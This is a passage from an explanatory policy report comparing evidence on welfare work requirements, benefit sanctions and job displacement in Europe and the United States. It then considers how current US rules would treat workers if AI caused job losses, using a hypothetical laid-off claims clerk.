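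|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of control group working | 12% | 6% | 29% | 10% |
| Exempt from duties | +4.0 | +1.8 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| More intensive help | +7.7* | +4.3 | −2.3 | +4.6 |
| Keeping more earnings | +6.5* | +2.5 | −8.1 | −0.3 |

More help and a better reward for part-time work moved some people in Utrecht into part-time jobs. Exemption had no significant effect anywhere, but the experiments could have been too small to detect even quite a large one. Utrecht had about 190 people in each group and Wageningen about 100, according to CPB's *Bijlagen bij publicatie Evaluatie experimenten Participatiewet*. By a rough calculation, the Utrecht estimate for exemption is compatible with anything from a loss of about three percentage points to a gain of about eleven. In Wageningen, a twelve-point gap in part-time work could have arisen by chance.

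The exemption may also have changed little in practice. Municipalities often had small budgets for supervising claimants, so some people in the control group probably heard from a caseworker only rarely. The exemption was also incomplete, because the decree authorizing the experiments (Staatsblad 2017) required municipalities to review after six months whether exempted claimants had made enough effort. The Utrecht and Wageningen participants were volunteers and may have been more motivated than other claimants, and the economy was strong.

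Verlaat and Zulkarnain (2022), in *Vervolgonderzoek experimenten Participatiewet*, followed the same people until September 2021, 21 months after the ordinary rules had returned. By then 24 percent of Utrecht's exempted group were working more than 12 hours a week, compared with 15 percent of the control group, a statistically significant difference. The group given intensive help had roughly kept its earlier gain, with 22 percent working more than 12 hours. In Wageningen, 12 percent of the people who had been allowed to keep more of their earnings were working more than 27 hours a week, compared with 21 percent of the control group, perhaps because the first group had looked for part-time jobs.

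The late gain in Utrecht can be explained in two opposite ways. Time without obligations may have made people more confident and self-reliant, which later helped them find work, or they may have found work because the obligations came back. The follow-up does not show which is right, because the pandemic fell in the same period and exemption had no significant effect in Deventer or Wageningen.

### Hartz IV and its sanctions

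In 2005 Germany merged its benefit for the long-term unemployed with social assistance, in a reform known as Hartz IV. A claimant who refused a reasonable job or dropped out of a program lost 30 percent of the standard allowance for three months. A second breach within a year cost 60 percent, and a third ended all payments, including those for rent and health insurance. In 2019 a single adult's allowance was €424 a month, so the first breach left about €297 and the second about €170. Missing an appointment reduced the allowance by 10 percent.

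Few claimants reached the higher steps. In an average month of 2019, about 3.1 percent of recipients who were fit to work were under a sanction, and 8.3 percent, or 401,000 people, were sanctioned at least once during the year, according to *Large drop in the number of sanctions over the past year* from the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, the federal employment agency. As in Britain, most sanctions were for missed appointments.

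According to the agency's research institute, IAB (2026), the German studies show that sanctioned claimants start work sooner but tend to earn less than they would have without a sanction. This is plausible because someone who has lost a third of a small income cannot wait for a better offer. The British government's draft study also found that sanctioned claimants earned less, but it did not find that they started work sooner. The German studies share the British study's main weakness, which is that they rely on benefit records instead of random assignment.

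An IAB study looked at couples who began claiming between April 2008 and March 2013. Women moved into work faster after their partners received a sanction, while men responded less. Both men and women became less likely to receive a sanction after their partner did, either because the household could not afford another cut or because they now took the threat seriously. Sanctions therefore affect more people than the official count includes, some of whom have broken no rule.

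### The Constitutional Court's ruling of 2019

The case that ended the highest sanctions began when a job center put a trained warehouse clerk forward for a warehouse job and he told the employer that he would rather work in sales. The job center cut his allowance by 30 percent, and raised the cut to 60 percent when he later failed to use a voucher for a trial in a sales job. The social court hearing his complaint asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the law was valid.

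The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in November 2019 and published an English summary, *Sanctions imposed on recipients of unemployment benefits to enforce their cooperation obligations* (2019). The constitution guarantees everyone the minimum needed for a dignified life, and that guarantee does not depend on a person's ability to support themselves. But the state may limit its help to people who cannot manage alone, and may require them to do what they reasonably can to find work, including taking a job outside their occupation or below their training.

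Sanctions faced a stricter test because they take away money people need to live on. Under that test, they are acceptable only if they actually lead claimants to meet their obligations and so help them out of need. The longer a sanction has existed, the less the legislature may rely on "mere assumptions" about its effects. By 2019 Germany had enforced these rules for more than a decade.

Under that standard, the judges accepted the 30 percent cut because it could plausibly deter people from breaking the rules. They rejected the 60 percent cut and the complete withdrawal of benefits because the government had no compelling evidence that they worked, and because a claimant who has lost everything may have no basis left for cooperating. Job centers also had to spare people in extreme hardship and could no longer make every cut last three months. Once a claimant cooperated or credibly promised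 to, the cut could last at most one more month, according to the full judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court (2019).

The judges left one exception, which lets the state stop the whole benefit while a person refuses, without good reason, a reasonable job that is actually available and would pay enough to live on. A job center in a district with no vacancies could hardly ever use this exception. Claimants there could also argue against search duties in general, because the judges justified those duties as a way out of need through work. The judges did not have to decide such a case.

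### Milder rules in 2023, stricter rules in 2026

From July 2022 the German parliament suspended sanctions for breaches of duty, leaving only a 10 percent cut for people who repeatedly missed appointments. The suspension ended after six months, when a new benefit called Bürgergeld ("citizen's benefit") replaced Hartz IV. Under the new rules, a first breach cut the benefit by 10 percent for one month, a second by 20 percent for two months and a third by 30 percent for three months. Job centers no longer had to put quick placement ahead of training. The government had wanted a six-month period almost free of sanctions for new claimants, but the opposition blocked it in the upper house.

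In 2024 Enzo Weber, an economist at IAB, compared Bürgergeld recipients with people on unemployment insurance, whose rules had not changed in the same way. He estimated that the reform had lowered the rate at which recipients moved into jobs by roughly 6 percent. If 30 of every 1,000 recipients had previously found work in a month, about 28 would now. The estimate does not isolate the effect of the milder sanctions, because the standard allowance rose by 12 percent at the same time and hundreds of thousands of Ukrainian refugees had recently joined the program.

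Germany had already begun to tighten its rules. From March 2024, job centers could stop the standard allowance for up to two months if someone persistently refused work. On 1 July 2026, a new basic support replaced Bürgergeld, with harsher sanctions, new limits on savings and stricter rules for parents, according to RTL's *Bürgergeld ist Geschichte! Das ändert sich jetzt für Millionen Menschen* (2026). A first breach of duty again cuts the allowance by 30 percent for three months. On an allowance of €563, that is a loss of about €507, compared with €56 for the same breach under the 2023 rules. Claimants who miss three appointments in a row can lose the whole allowance, and eventually the money for their rent.

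That last rule is the most legally doubtful. The government argues that someone who never appears cannot be shown to need help. Critics reply that the Constitutional Court allowed benefits to be stopped completely for people who turn down a real job, and that missing an appointment is not the same as turning down a job.

The government hoped the reform would save billions of euros, according to ntv's *Das Bürgergeld ist am Ende* (2026). By autumn, Schwarzwälder Bote's *Sanktionen ohne Wirkung* reported that the federal budget had gained nothing and that spending might keep rising. In late November, the Federal Employment Agency still had no data on whether the reform worked, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Nahles* (2026).

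About 1.8 million people on basic support were unemployed in October 2026, 2 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Weniger Arbeitslose in Grundsicherung* (2026). Over the same year, the number of unemployed people on insurance benefits rose by more than 7 percent because the economy was weak. These figures are weak evidence so far that the reform has reduced claims, because most of the year had passed before the new rules began. The whole fall of 36,000 was also among foreign citizens, chiefly Syrians and Ukrainians, whereas stricter sanctions should have moved some German citizens off the rolls as well.

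More than half of the 3.8 million recipients who are able to work do not count as unemployed. Many of them are in school, caring for someone, in a program or already working, which limits how many people a tougher job-search rule can affect.

### People far from work and people close to it

In Finland and the Netherlands, lifting conditions did not measurably reduce employment. Both experiments took place while employers were hiring, when searching less for work should have reduced employment the most. The results are therefore evidence against the prediction that many claimants would stop working once they were free of obligations.

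But the results do not show that conditions never matter, because most participants had little chance of a job under any rules. A third of the Finnish recipients had only basic schooling, a quarter had a foreign first language and 16 percent had a recorded disability. Only 18 percent of the control group had work at the end of the first year. If conditions move people into jobs mainly when they could find work quickly, as the American experiments suggest, lifting them for this group would change little.

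Studies of Dutch people with longer work records found larger effects. Until 2004, the Netherlands excused unemployed people from job search once they reached the age of 57 and a half. Patrick Hullegie and Jan van Ours found that people on unemployment insurance became less likely to find work once they reached that age. Marloes Lammers and colleagues found that more older claimants took jobs after the exemption ended, though more also moved onto disability benefits. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI would resemble these insured claimants more than the Finnish recipients, as long as other employers were still hiring people like them.

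The evidence suggests that governments can excuse people with poor job prospects from having to look for work with little or no loss of employment, but that requiring a job search brings some people with a recent work record back to work sooner. Neither experiment was precise enough to rule out a small drop in employment, and in Finland the better reward for working could have hidden one.

A small, temporary experiment also cannot show how a permanent change would affect people's habits and expectations. Finland paid about one in 90 of the people who qualified. The recipients' friends and neighbors still had to look for work, and the recipients knew they would have to again in January 2019. If everyone were permanently exempt, the expectation that unemployed people look for work might weaken over the years, and more people might stop looking.

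In a commentary on the Finnish results reposted by Subjective Newsreader (2020), the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argued that a generous basic income would depend much less on its immediate effect on work than on how it changed health, skills and motivation over a lifetime. Easier movement between jobs, education and voluntary work might improve all of these, but the two-year experiment was too short to find out. Verho and colleagues add that the experiment left taxes unchanged, while a national scheme would need higher taxes, which could discourage people already in work.

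Germany's 2023 reform came closer to a real test because it covered the whole country and had no planned end. But it lasted three and a half years, and the larger allowance and the arrival of the refugees make even its short-run effects hard to measure.

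## What the cases share, and why effects shrink when jobs are scarce

The table compares a dozen cases, including Germany's reform, in which a government imposed, eased or lifted a work condition, or supplied the work.

| Case | Jobs available | Who supplied the work | Employment | Benefit receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, search test, 1921–30 | Scarce in coal and other export trades | Employers | Not measured | Nearly three million refusals |
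| Britain, Restart, from 1987 | Growing nationally, scarce in the coalfields | Employers | Slightly more men in work | Ten points lower at first |
| Britain, Jobseeker's Allowance, 1996 | Growing | Employers | Men 4 to 5 percent less likely to have earnings the next year | Record fall |
| US welfare-to-work experiments, 1990s | Local unemployment of 4.6 to 11.7 percent | Mostly employers | Five-year earnings 1 to 25 percent higher | Two to six months less on welfare |
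| US cash welfare, 2007–09 | Scarce; unemployment reached 10 percent | Mostly employers, with some subsidized jobs | Not measured separately | Up 13 percent, against 45 percent for food stamps |
| Food stamps in Virginia, 2013–15 | Recovering; worst-hit counties left out | Employers | No measurable change | 23 points lower after 18 months |
| Medicaid in Arkansas, 2018 | Plentiful; unemployment below 4 percent | Employers | No measurable change | A quarter of those covered lost insurance |
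| East German job creation, from 1990 | Very scarce | The state | Ordinary jobs no likelier afterwards, except for the long-term unemployed | Up to 400,000 people in paid places |
| Argentina, Plan Jefes y Jefas, 2002 | Very scarce; unemployment of 21.5 percent | Local governments and charities | Unemployment 2.5 points lower, mostly from program work | Two million households joined |
| Marienthal job guarantee, 2020–24 | Available nearby | Mostly the state | 555 more days in work, 518 of them subsidized | Long-term unemployment 1.5 points lower |
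| Finland and the Netherlands, conditions lifted, 2017–19 | Available | Employers | No clear change from lifting conditions | Finns kept the payment if they found work |
| Germany, milder sanctions, 2023 | Available, in a weak economy | Employers | About 6 percent fewer moves into jobs | No separate estimate |

### Patterns and exceptions

Conditions kept people off benefits almost everywhere officials enforced them, whether or not jobs were scarce. Their effect on employment varied much more. Conditions raised employment in most of the American welfare experiments and for men in Restart, where staff also helped people look for work. Claimants who had to meet conditions with little or no help did no better, as in Virginia and Arkansas, or slightly worse, as under Jobseeker's Allowance. When the state provided jobs, employment rose at once because those jobs counted as employment, but few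 participants moved into ordinary jobs sooner than they otherwise would have.

Job scarcity does not explain every weak result. Arkansas had plenty of jobs, but its work requirement still did not measurably raise employment because nearly everyone it covered was already working or should have been exempt. Scarcity did not rule out success either. Riverside's job-search program raised earnings by 17 percent when local unemployment was close to 12 percent.

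The cases also differ in their claimants, penalties and decades, so the table cannot show how much of any difference is due to a shortage of jobs. A simple example shows why a shortage should matter.

### One hundred jobseekers and twenty vacancies

Suppose 100 people in a town are claiming a benefit and looking for work, and employers have 20 vacancies. Everyone searches equally hard, so each person has a 20 percent chance of getting a job. The government then requires 50 of them to search twice as hard. If each person's chance is proportional to their effort, those 50 now account for 100 of the 150 units of effort. They get two-thirds of the jobs, about 13.3, and their chance rises to 26.7 percent. The other 50 share the remaining 6.7 jobs, so their chance falls to 13.3 percent, and the total number of people hired is still 20.

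An evaluator who compared the two groups would find that people required to search were twice as likely to have a job, and would credit the rule with a gain of 13.3 percentage points, although the true gain is zero. If the government extended the rule to all 100 people, each would again have a 20 percent chance of a job, despite the extra applications.

The benefit rolls can still shrink. Suppose ten of the 50 find the rule too burdensome, stop claiming and stop looking for work. Employers still fill 20 jobs, but the number of claimants falls from 100 to 70 instead of 80. The government saves money, but employment does not change, and ten people have neither a wage nor a benefit.

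The result depends on how many extra jobs employers create. They may create some because more applications make vacancies quicker and cheaper to fill. The next table shows the outcome if they create zero, four or ten extra jobs.

| Extra jobs created | Vacancies | Chance of a job for the 50 who must search harder | Chance of a job for the other 50 | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 26.7% | 13.3% | 20 |
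| Four | 24 | 32% | 16% | 24 |
| Ten | 30 | 40% | 20% | 30 |

With ten extra jobs, nobody loses and the rule is a clear success. With four, total hiring rises, but the chance of being hired falls from 20 to 16 percent for people not subject to the rule. The gap between the groups is 13.3, 16 or 20 points across the three cases, so an ordinary trial would show a large gain in each.

### Job rationing

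Economists disagree about how employers respond when people search harder for work. In the standard model, associated with Christopher Pissarides, a firm can use any number of workers at the going wage and is limited only by the cost of finding them. When people search harder, firms open vacancies until there are as many per unit of search effort as before, so they would create all ten extra jobs.

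Pascal Michaillat challenged this model in 2012 with a theory of job rationing, which assumes that each additional worker adds less to a firm's output than the previous one and that wages do not fall to make up the difference. In a simplified version by Crépon and colleagues, a firm hires until the last worker's output just covers their wage plus the cost of recruiting them.

Suppose a repair shop pays its mechanics $600 a week. A fifth mechanic would bring in only $650 a week because the shop has a limited number of lifts, and recruiting costs average $80 a week. The shop would lose $30 a week by hiring, so it doesn't. If more people apply and recruiting costs fall to $40, the shop gains $10 a week by hiring the mechanic, so it does. If a slump then cuts the number of customers and a fifth mechanic would bring in only $500, the shop would not hire even if recruiting cost nothing.

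In good times, many firms are like the shop before the slump, and extra applications can lead them to hire. In a slump, more firms would turn down an applicant even if recruiting were free, so searching harder mostly changes who gets the remaining jobs.

Both of Michaillat's assumptions hold better over months than over decades. Crépon and colleagues justify the first by saying that some resource, such as equipment or management, is fixed in the short run. Given time, the shop can build another bay, wages can fall behind prices, and new firms can open, so job rationing is a weaker guide to the effects of a permanent rule in a normal economy. A job shortage would last longer if something kept making an extra worker less valuable to employers, as AI might.

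Camille Landais, Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez applied the theory to unemployment insurance in research that circulated by 2012 and was published in final form in 2018. The standard formula for setting benefits, named after Martin Baily, weighs the value of insurance against the employment lost when claimants search less for work. When jobs are rationed, that loss is smaller because another jobseeker soon takes the vacancy a claimant passes up. Landais, Michaillat and Saez concluded that benefits should be more generous in slumps.

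They also put the results of the French counseling experiment into their model. According to Crépon and colleagues, the ideal share of past wages for benefits to replace was ten percentage points higher than under the standard formula, and another five points higher in bad times. If the standard formula gave someone half of an $800 weekly wage, or $400, the adjusted formula would give $480, and $520 in a slump.

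The same reasoning applies to job-search requirements. If searching less reduces employment only slightly, requiring people to search more can raise it only slightly. But generous benefits may also let workers hold out for higher pay, which would discourage hiring. The French program did not affect wages, but it offered people help with searching without changing their benefits, so its results don't show whether benefits have this effect.

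### The French test of displacement

The French counseling experiment tested for job rationing. Most of the gain for graduates who were offered counseling seemed to come from jobs that would otherwise have gone to graduates who were not. About a third of those offered counseling enrolled, so the effect on participants was larger than the average effect on everyone offered it.

Crépon and colleagues estimated that about 36 of every 1,000 participants had a stable job within eight months because of the program. But for every 1,000 participants, there were about 2,300 eligible graduates in the same areas who received no counseling, and 48 of them lacked a stable job because of the program. These estimates imply a net loss of about 12 stable jobs, though the margin of error is wide enough to include no net effect. Without comparison areas that had no program, the researchers would have estimated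 a gain of 57 jobs per 1,000 participants.

Counseling cost about €1,160 per person, €585 more than the ordinary employment service. If the program had displaced nobody, €100,000 would have bought 9.7 jobs, each found about four months early, but after allowing for displacement it bought none.

The design may explain why the losses among other graduates did not grow as the share offered help rose. Graduates eligible for counseling made up on average 19 percent of young jobseekers, so raising the share offered help from a quarter to three-quarters affected fewer than one in ten young jobseekers. In occupations where graduates made up most of the competition, the loss of longer fixed-term jobs was about three times as large. This pattern did not appear for stable jobs overall. The losses were also concentrated among men, which the researchers had not expected and could not firmly explain.

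The theory's main prediction is that displacement is worse where jobs are scarce. To test it, Crépon and his co-authors looked separately at graduates who entered the experiment between April and July 2008 in regions with above-average unemployment. These graduates were looking for work as the recession began, with unemployment at about 11 percent, compared with 8.2 percent in the rest of the sample. In these weak markets, taking part raised a graduate's chance of a stable job by 14.5 percentage points, while the chance for those left out fell by 7.7 points. Elsewhere, participants gained 3.6 points and those left out had no measurable loss.

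These estimates come from a small part of the sample, and the regions and entry dates may have differed in other ways, such as agency quality. But displacement was not significant in the same regions before the recession or in stronger regions during it, as the theory predicts. A search requirement backed by sanctions should displace people in the same way if it makes claimants search harder, and should displace fewer if it makes many of them give up.

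### Fifty-nine American welfare offices

The American welfare experiments allow a different test, because they took place in offices with very different local unemployment rates. Programs could plausibly have larger effects where jobs are plentiful, because the people they prepare can find work, or smaller effects, because most people would find work without help and those left on welfare would be the hardest to employ.

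In *Modeling the Performance of Welfare-to-Work Programs*, Bloom, Hill and Riccio (2001) pooled lotteries from California's GAIN program, Florida's Project Independence, and the national evaluation that included Portland and Atlanta. The lotteries covered 69,399 people in 59 offices, where unemployment ranged from 3.5 to 14.3 percent and averaged 7.4 percent. They examined how each office's effect on earnings over two years varied with local unemployment, how staff ran the program, the services people received and who the clients were.

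The average program raised earnings by $879 over two years, or 18 percent. Each additional percentage point of unemployment reduced that gain by $94, other things being equal. At 10.5 percent unemployment, about three points above the average, the expected gain was $588. The estimate held up in almost all the checks the researchers ran, such as leaving out the offices with the most extreme results.

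If the gain falls in a straight line as unemployment rises, it would be about $230 in the office with the highest unemployment and would disappear at around 17 percent. The second figure is unreliable because no office had unemployment that high. Bloom and colleagues warn that their straight line may hold only for small changes, and that unemployment might matter little until it passes some threshold.

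Management mattered even more than unemployment. Gains were $720 larger in offices where staff put much more emphasis than average on getting a job quickly (one standard deviation more), while a one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment reduced gains by $291. This helps explain how Riverside did well in a weak economy. An office could more than make up for a poor job market by running its program differently, at least for the people in the program.

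The lotteries make the estimated gain at each office reliable, but unemployment did not vary at random across offices. Offices in places with high unemployment may have differed in other ways that the researchers did not measure. The study also cannot detect whether participants took jobs that other people would have held.

In *Welfare-to-Work Programs in America, 1980 to 2005*, Gorey (2009) found very limited support in earlier pooled studies for an effect of job availability. Gorey suggested that the unemployment rate was a poor measure of job availability because it omits people who have stopped looking for work. Gorey instead used the share of Black men outside the labor force, reasoning that they were the first to be shut out when good jobs were scarce, and applied this measure to 65 results from American randomized trials.

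For the first three years, the programs did about equally well whether few or many men in a place had left the labor force. Participants were 6 percent more likely than the control group to have a job in places where few had left and 5 percent more likely where many had. After four to six years, they were 7 percent more likely to have a job in the first kind of place and no more likely in the second. This fits the idea that a program can help people find a first job sooner almost anywhere, but the gain lasts only if the job market is decent. However, only three long-term results came from places where many men had left the labor force, so a few new studies could overturn the pattern.

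Gorey also found that programs that increased the use of child care had much larger effects on employment, even where jobs were scarce. He counted a program as providing child care mainly if its participants used more of it than the control group. But mothers who find jobs need child care, so a program that raised employment for some other reason could also have been counted. The finding probably overstates what child care achieves by itself.

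### Larger effects in slumps

The largest review of such programs, *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015), found instead that they tended to help participants more if economic growth was slow while they were enrolled. It collected 857 estimates from 207 studies of training, job-search help, subsidized jobs and similar programs in many countries.

In Germany, Denmark, France and the United States, which supplied the most estimates, the review implies that a program would raise participants' employment by about ten percentage points more if the economy grew three points more slowly. That is surprisingly large, since the average program raised employment by only 1.6 points in the first year after it ended and 5.4 points in the second. German programs supplied 147 of the 200 estimates behind this result, and those that began in the slow-growth years of the early 2000s largely drove it.

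The evidence is weaker for all countries taken together. The link with slow growth is not quite statistically significant, and the link with high unemployment points in the same direction but could easily be due to chance. Three earlier studies, one covering several European countries, one German and one Swedish, also found larger effects when unemployment was high.

Card and colleagues offer two explanations. Employers can be choosier in a slump, so a qualification or recent experience is more valuable. Or the programs may look better because more people who are easy to employ enter them when unemployment rises. The researchers cannot tell from their review which is right.

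About half of the estimates concern training, and only eight come from programs that mainly monitored job search and threatened sanctions. Many of the training programs were compulsory for people on unemployment benefits, but the review is still much better evidence about what to offer in a slump than about whether to enforce a job-search rule.

### Nevada's mandatory reviews

The best evidence that an enforced search condition can work in a slump comes from Nevada. In 2009 the state began requiring randomly chosen new claimants of unemployment insurance in its two largest metropolitan areas to attend a meeting. It excluded people on temporary layoff, in training or hired through a union hall. Michaelides and Mueser (2017), in *Are Reemployment Services Effective?*, studied those who began collecting benefits in the second half of that year, when Nevada's unemployment rate averaged more than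 12 percent, before rising to nearly 14 percent.

A letter sent with the first payment warned recipients that they would lose benefits if they missed a meeting with staff. The meeting was usually in the second to fourth week and lasted about an hour. Staff checked whether each person qualified for benefits and was looking for work, and disqualified those who failed either check. They helped the others write a résumé and a job search plan, and referred them directly to employers with suitable vacancies.

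People called to a meeting left unemployment insurance sooner than the control group and had higher employment and earnings over the next six quarters. As in Kentucky, some left before their meeting or lost their benefits at it. But a substantial part of the effect came after most people had attended, when they had nothing more to fear from the program. Michaelides and Mueser conclude that the help itself was useful, and show that differences in who remained on benefits cannot explain the later exits.

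*The Labor Market Effects of US Reemployment Policy* (Michaelides and Mueser, 2020) compared four American programs from the recession and found that all of them raised employment and saved more in benefits than they cost. The program that only referred people to services had the smallest effect, which came entirely from some people leaving to avoid the requirement. Straight Talk on Evidence (2020), a site that reviews program evaluations, reported that a second Nevada trial in very different economic conditions also produced sizable earnings gains, which lasted at least three years. Nevada's program therefore seems to work in both strong and weak economies.

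The trial could not detect displacement. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Impact of the Reemployment and Eligibility Assessment Initiative*, about 33,000 people were eligible and the state selected about 5,100 of them. Nevada had roughly 150,000 unemployed people at the time. Suppose the reviews put an extra 5% of those selected, about 255 people, into work, and each took a job that another jobseeker would otherwise have gotten. Spread over 150,000 people, that loss would reduce each person's chance of a job by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to show up in a comparison with the control group.

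### How both sets of findings can be true

Part of the disagreement is about whose employment the studies measure. Card and colleagues say the studies they reviewed measure, at best, the effect on participants compared with similar people who did not take part. In the French experiment, that effect was larger in weak labor markets, but so were the losses among graduates who did not get counseling. An evaluator looking only at participants would have concluded, as the review did, that counseling worked best in the recession, and would have missed the harm to other graduates.

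The review and the study of the 59 offices both measured effects on participants, so displacement cannot explain why their results differ. The programs and their timing may explain the difference. The welfare programs raised the share of people receiving vocational training by only five percentage points, compared with 17 points for job-search help and 11 for basic education. Bloom and colleagues also counted earnings over the two years after the lottery, so their results depend heavily on how soon people found work, and a program can do less to speed that up when there are fewer vacancies. If the town in the example has ten vacancies instead of 20, the same rule raises the required searchers' chance of a job only from 10 to 13.3 percent, and the gap between the groups halves to 6.7 points.

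Training works differently because people mostly search for work after it ends, and because lock-in does less harm where jobs are scarce, as in East Germany. Card and colleagues found that programs did best when people enrolled in a downturn and left once the economy had improved. This agrees with the result from the welfare offices, where searching also helped most when there were jobs to find.

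Nevada's claimants also had better prospects than most welfare recipients, because they had recently held a job. Employers still hire during a recession as workers quit, retire or move, and in the United States they hired more than three million people a month even in 2009. A prompt review and a direct referral could help an unemployed cook in Las Vegas get one of those jobs before someone else. Reviewing every claimant would help less if most of them were competing for the same openings, and no trial in Nevada tested that.

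All of these studies took place in economies that later recovered or were never in a slump. The strongest case for running programs in bad times depends on a later recovery, when trainees find work. In a place like the British coalfields, where the main employer had gone for good, people finishing a course would have faced the same shortage of jobs as when they started.

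## How present rules would work if AI removed jobs

The United States has not yet had mass job losses from AI, so nobody knows whether they would be more like a temporary slump or the closure of Britain's coal mines. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but the rate fell because about 178,000 people left the labor force. One economist called the figures "awesomely strong" and another called them "shockingly weak".

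### What is known in late 2026

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no economy-wide displacement in these records through June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while it grew by about 10 percent in less exposed occupations. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. This gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Experienced workers had no such gap.

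Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

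Evidence from other countries is mixed. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

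Forecasts differ far more than the data do. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. The same month the researcher Ege Erdil put the median date for full automation at 2040. Even a correct forecast of what AI can do would not be enough to predict how many people will lose work, because firms take time to reorganize and customers may want more of whatever becomes cheaper.

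### Three scenarios

In slow reallocation, AI takes over tasks gradually and most people who lose a job find another within months, perhaps at lower pay. There is some historical support for this. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* notes that past technologies displaced workers, but people on average found different jobs. It adds that the Industrial Revolution seems to have caused some workers great hardship, and that average heights and weights fell.

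In concentrated loss, demand collapses all over the country for particular occupations, such as customer service or bookkeeping, while other employers go on hiring.

In a lasting shortage, there are fewer jobs than people who want them, even after the economy recovers. Economists normally expect this kind of job rationing to end. A country could also move from one scenario to another, and for the first year or two officials might not know which one they were in.

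### What the unemployment triggers would miss

In most states, a waiver of the food stamp work requirement requires unemployment above 10 percent, while the Medicaid exception requires at least 8 percent or one and a half times the national rate. If unemployment rose from 4 to 7.5 percent in every county, about six million more people would be out of work, and the national rate would be the highest since 2013, apart from the pandemic. Both work requirements would still apply in full everywhere, because no county would reach 8 percent and one and a half times the national rate would have risen from 6 to 11.25 percent.

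Unemployment rates vary by county, so some counties would get relief from the work requirements. If every county's rate rose by 3.5 points from its current level, those that began at 4.5 percent or more would qualify for the Medicaid exception, but only those that began above 6.5 percent would qualify for a food stamp waiver.

Both triggers also miss people who have given up looking for work, because the official definition of unemployment, which Moody's Analytics' *Georgia* reproduces, counts only those who made specific efforts to find a job. Suppose 96 people in a labor force of 100 are employed, and 10 of them lose their jobs. If all 10 look for work, the unemployment rate is 14 percent. If 7 of them stop looking, the labor force shrinks to 93, of whom 7 are unemployed, and the rate is 7.5 percent. The next table shows which exceptions a state could use if the same thing happened everywhere.

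| Of the ten who lost their jobs | Unemployment rate | Food stamp waiver | Medicaid exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| All search | 14% | Yes | Yes |
| Five stop searching | 9.5% | No | Yes |
| Seven stop searching | 7.5% | No | No |

The official unemployment rate counts anyone who did an hour of paid work in the week as employed, and it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Suppose four people in a labor force of 100 are unemployed and another ten lose their jobs. If all ten looked for work, the rate would be 14 percent. If three took a few hours of delivery work and four gave up looking, it would be 7.3 percent, although none of the ten would have the 80 hours a month that food stamps require.

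The unemployment rate can fall because jobseekers leave the labor force, and the November 2026 figures are a small example. The rate fell by about a tenth of a point, which is how much the departure of 178,000 jobseekers from a labor force of roughly 170 million would lower it by itself. Some of those who left had probably retired, and the figures do not show whether AI played a part.

Benefit rules also affect the measured unemployment rate. People on unemployment insurance have to search for work, so they are counted as unemployed. Once their insurance runs out, they lose that reason to keep applying, and those who become discouraged and stop looking are no longer counted, which lowers the rate. In a long job shortage, the rate could fall towards the triggers, or below them, without any new jobs.

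Job losses concentrated in one occupation would do little to trigger exceptions to work requirements. If an occupation employed 3 percent of the labor force, spread evenly across the country, and half of its workers lost their jobs and kept searching, unemployment would rise from 4 to 5.5 percent. No county would get an exception. In 2025, Congress abolished the ground for food stamp waivers that would have fitted this case best, a lack of jobs in declining occupations.

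### From a layoff to the time limit

Maria, a hypothetical claims clerk, is 45, single and without children, and earns $900 a week at an insurance company. She loses her job at the start of January 2027. Her state has expanded Medicaid and begins enforcing the program's work requirement that month.

She starts on unemployment insurance. EPI's *Economic Growth*, from a think tank close to the labor movement, says benefits replace less than 40 percent of wages on average, so this example uses a benefit of $350 a week, or about $1,500 a month. She has to look for work and report her search. If employers are hiring people like her, this rule may well bring her back to work sooner, as the reviews in Nevada and Kentucky did for claimants there.

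While her benefits last, the other two work requirements hardly affect her. Food stamp rules exempt people who meet the job search conditions of unemployment insurance, though at $1,500 a month she would get little or nothing in food stamps. Her income is low enough for Medicaid but well above the $580 a month that satisfies its work requirement.

After 26 weeks, at the end of June, her unemployment payments stop. She now qualifies for much more in food stamps, but the three-month limit starts. Her job applications, which were compulsory the week before, no longer count towards any requirement. Unless she meets the 80-hour rule, her food stamps end on 1 October.

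She keeps Medicaid longer. If the state requires only one month of compliance, the insurance payments she received in the spring are enough for her July renewal, and she loses coverage only after the next renewal, in January 2028.

If she worked 12 hours a week in a shop at $15 an hour, she would earn about $780 a month, enough to keep Medicaid. But 52 hours a month is too few for food stamps, so her months on them would still count toward the time limit.

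EPI reports that many states pay unemployment insurance for fewer than 26 weeks. In a state that pays for 12, her insurance would end in late March and her food stamps at the end of June, three months earlier than in a state that pays for 26.

Extended Benefits, a permanent program, suits a recession much better than a lasting job shortage. It adds up to 13 weeks of unemployment benefits, or 20 in some cases, where unemployment is high and rising. In states that use its broader trigger, the unemployment rate must average at least 6.5 percent over three months and be at least 1.1 times the rate in the same months of one of the two previous years. If unemployment jumped from 4 to 7.5 percent, Maria would get the extra weeks in such a state. If it then stayed at 7.5 percent, the trigger would switch off in the third year, because the rate would no longer be higher than in either of the two previous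 years.

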